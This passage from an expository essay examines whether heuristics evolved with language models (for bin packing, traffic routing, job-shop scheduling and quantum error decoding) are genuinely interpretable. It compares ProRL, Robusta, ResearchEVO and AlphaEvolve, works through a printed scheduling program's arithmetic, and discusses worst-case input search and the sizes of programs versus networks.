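The 13 items fit into two bins, but only if each bin contains a single size, because no mixture of sixths and sevenths fills a bin exactly. BestFit puts the first six items together, whatever their sizes. The chance that all six match is 8 in 1,716, so BestFit almost always uses three bins. With n items of size 1/n and n + 1 items of size 1/(n + 1), the ratio of bins used to bins needed approaches 1.5 as n grows. The worst ratio previously proved for random order was 1.3.

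Researchers can edit neural networks too, but the result is harder to interpret. As the fact-editing experiments showed, an edit can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

### Finding the inputs on which a rule fails

Software can calculate the inputs on which some rules perform badly. Karimi and colleagues used this technique in Robusta, a system that repairs heuristics. They started with Microsoft's traffic rule, which routes small flows first.

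Suppose the links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a longer detour from A to C can carry 50. The network has to send 100 units from A to B, 100 from B to C and 50 from A to C. The rule sends the small flow along the shortest path, through B. That leaves only 50 units on each link for the large flows, so 150 of the 250 units arrive. If the small flow took the detour, all 250 would arrive.

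A tool called MetaOpt finds such cases automatically. It takes a mathematical model of the rule and another of the best possible routing, then searches for the traffic x that makes this gap as large as possible:

gap(x) = best(x) − rule(x).

Another tool, XPlain, groups the bad cases into regions. Robusta evolves a separate rule for each of five regions, testing candidates on bad cases from that region and giving the language model suggestions based on the failures. Operators can then choose a rule for the current traffic, or run several and keep the best result.

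Karimi and colleagues tested the evolved rules on 1,500 cases that the language model had not seen, in a network with 20 nodes. The gaps are percentages of the original rule's gap:

| Method | Worst gap | Average gap | Running time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% | 0.96 |
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1.00 |

In another test, they evolved a rule on a smaller network and used it unchanged on one with 196 nodes. It reduced the worst gap from 46% to 27%.

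However, the analysis covered only the original rule. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model, which the language models could not supply for the new rules, and no existing tool could explain why evolved code fails. Karimi and colleagues therefore kept using the bad cases they had calculated for the original rule. The new rules may have other weaknesses that these cases don't reveal, so 0.5% is not a guaranteed limit.

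Other tools avoid this problem by running the program instead of modelling it. RAISE, for example, searches for difficult item sizes by evolving 18 numbers that describe their distribution. Without this search, the final rule's average waste rose from 1.95% to 3.60%.

Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, searched for problems that take exact solvers a long time. The hardest of 100,000 random factory-scheduling problems took one solver 4.5 seconds, while the hardest one their search found took 238.6 seconds. They propose that every experimental paper report the hardest inputs that such a search finds for the paper's own solver. The search needs only to run the solver, so researchers could test a neural network in the same way, and readable code has no advantage in this kind of test.

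Readable code is more useful in *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026), which compares pairs of heuristics. A language model reads both programs and writes code that generates problems on which one should beat the other. The system evolves problems that favor each program, then fits a small decision tree to show which measurable features of a problem go with a win for each. This partly shows when a program will stop beating an alternative, but not why. If the search finds no problem on which one program wins, the system treats the other as better everywhere, though a longer search might disprove this.

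### Which programs deserve to be called interpretable

Developers disagree about which evolved programs people can understand. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling as a "black-box" improvement and its own system's results as human-interpretable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) also calls the factory-scheduling programs from its own system, ProRL, interpretable. We can compare these claims by asking what each line of a program does, what the program will do on a new input, and why and when it wins.

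ProRL's programs choose among standard scheduling rules. The printed example is

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how much the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the lengths of the remaining operations vary. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program chooses the job with the fewest operations remaining.

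Anyone can do this arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the values of the 12 weights, which an optimizer tuned. On the largest benchmark problems, ProRL's schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.7% for the best single scheduling rule. But Hu and colleagues trained ProRL for 10,000 practice runs on each problem, so these results don't show how a program would do in a factory it hadn't practised on.

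They also had ChatGPT explain the program. According to its summary, the program favours jobs with the most work remaining when "resources are balanced". If "resources" means machines, this is backwards, because LD is higher when machine loads are less balanced and its weight in the first condition is positive. ProRL's developers call LD "machine load balance", which may have caused the confusion.

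As an example of verification, the paper plots 20,000 sampled decisions and finds that the three scheduling rules form clear regions. Conditions of this form always divide the possible inputs into regions with straight boundaries, so a program with random weights might well produce a similar picture. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

One of Zhao and colleagues' results is a rule for quantum error correction. A decoder works out which errors occurred in a quantum computer from the alarms they triggered. Each possible error has a weight, and the decoder chooses the explanation with the lowest total weight, so raising an error's weight makes the decoder treat it as less likely. The evolved rule multiplies the weight by 1.5 for errors at the boundary, by 1.2 for errors that affect the stored information directly, and by 1.3 for errors that trigger a single isolated alarm.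 On data from Google's hardware, it lowered the average failure rate from 0.257 to 0.254.

After the search, a language model wrote a paper explaining the rule, a step Zhao and colleagues call "post-hoc rationalization". The paper justifies the factor of 1.2 by saying that such errors are exposed to correlated measurement errors. But an extra source of error should make them more likely, which would normally call for a lower weight. The factor could still be right if the original weights exaggerated these errors, but the paper doesn't mention this. It also states that the constants came from varying each one on a validation set, whereas Zhao and colleagues say they came from the evolutionary search, which ran only about 30 evaluations.

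| Program | What does each line do? | What will it do on a new input? | Why does it win, and when will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL's scheduling program | clear | easy to calculate | weights unexplained, no test on unseen problems |
| ResearchEVO's decoder rule | clear | easy to calculate | reasons added later, at least one doubtful |
| AlphaEvolve's data-centre rule | clear | easy to calculate | penalty for imbalance explained, equal weights not |

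By these standards, the data-centre rule is explained at least as well as the two programs that their developers call interpretable. It is a short formula that DeepMind has published, so "black box" describes it poorly. Zhao and colleagues are right that parts of its success remain unexplained, but the same is true of their own rule.

### Unexplained constants in human-written code

One objection to this criticism of evolved programs is that human-written code also contains unexplained numbers. The square-root function in Quake III has one, and some hand-written routing code has several. Human-written rules can also fail badly on unusual inputs. Karimi and colleagues cite evidence that the kind of traffic Microsoft's rule handles badly can reduce performance by 30%. BestFit has no constants and researchers have studied it for decades, yet people recognised one of its weaknesses only with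 FunSearch's help.

The objection is right that the same standard should apply to all code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. By that standard, reading can also fail to explain why a human-written program succeeds, but this doesn't make evolved programs any better explained.

There are also differences of degree. In EvoTrace's mathematical runs, evolution added numbers to programs faster than it added lines. A programmer who picks a number usually has a purpose in mind, even if the exact value is a guess, whereas a search keeps a number if the program scores well.

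### Size and notation

Another objection is that size matters more than notation. A short program is easier to understand than a large network, but so is a small network, and nobody can read a million lines of code closely. ProRL supports this view. Each of its conditions adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total is above zero, as a simple artificial neuron does. The printed program could be drawn as two neurons connected to three scheduling rules and be just as easy to follow.

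Hu and colleagues compare ProRL with a neural network that chooses among the same scheduling rules. The network has five inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and five outputs, which gives it about 4,900 adjustable numbers, while the printed program has 12. Because the two differ so much in size, the comparison can't show how much of the program's clarity comes from being code rather than from being small.

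ProRL limits its programs to four nested levels, partly because people find large programs hard to understand. This limit may reduce performance. Under certain assumptions, the best program of depth d provably falls short of the ideal policy by at most K · cᵈ, where K is a constant and c is less than 1. If c is 0.5, each additional level halves this maximum shortfall but can roughly double the number of conditions someone has to read.

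Size strongly affects whether people can follow a program and predict its output, but it matters less for explaining why the program succeeds. The packing rule c14 scores in three short steps, yet experts still needed experiments to work out its strategy. The network with 85 perfect circuits had only two layers of three neurons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies in evolved formulas may also be hard for people to decipher by hand.

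Notation also affects what a search finds. Nikoleit and colleagues also looked for bad inputs for BestFit with an ordinary local search, which adjusts a list of numbers directly instead of evolving a program that generates it. The best list it found had 13 irregular item sizes, from 0.003 to 0.540 of a bin, and a ratio of 1.478. The list of sixths and sevenths, which came from a program, also has 13 items, but unlike the other list, it has a pattern that people could extend to larger cases and use in a proof.
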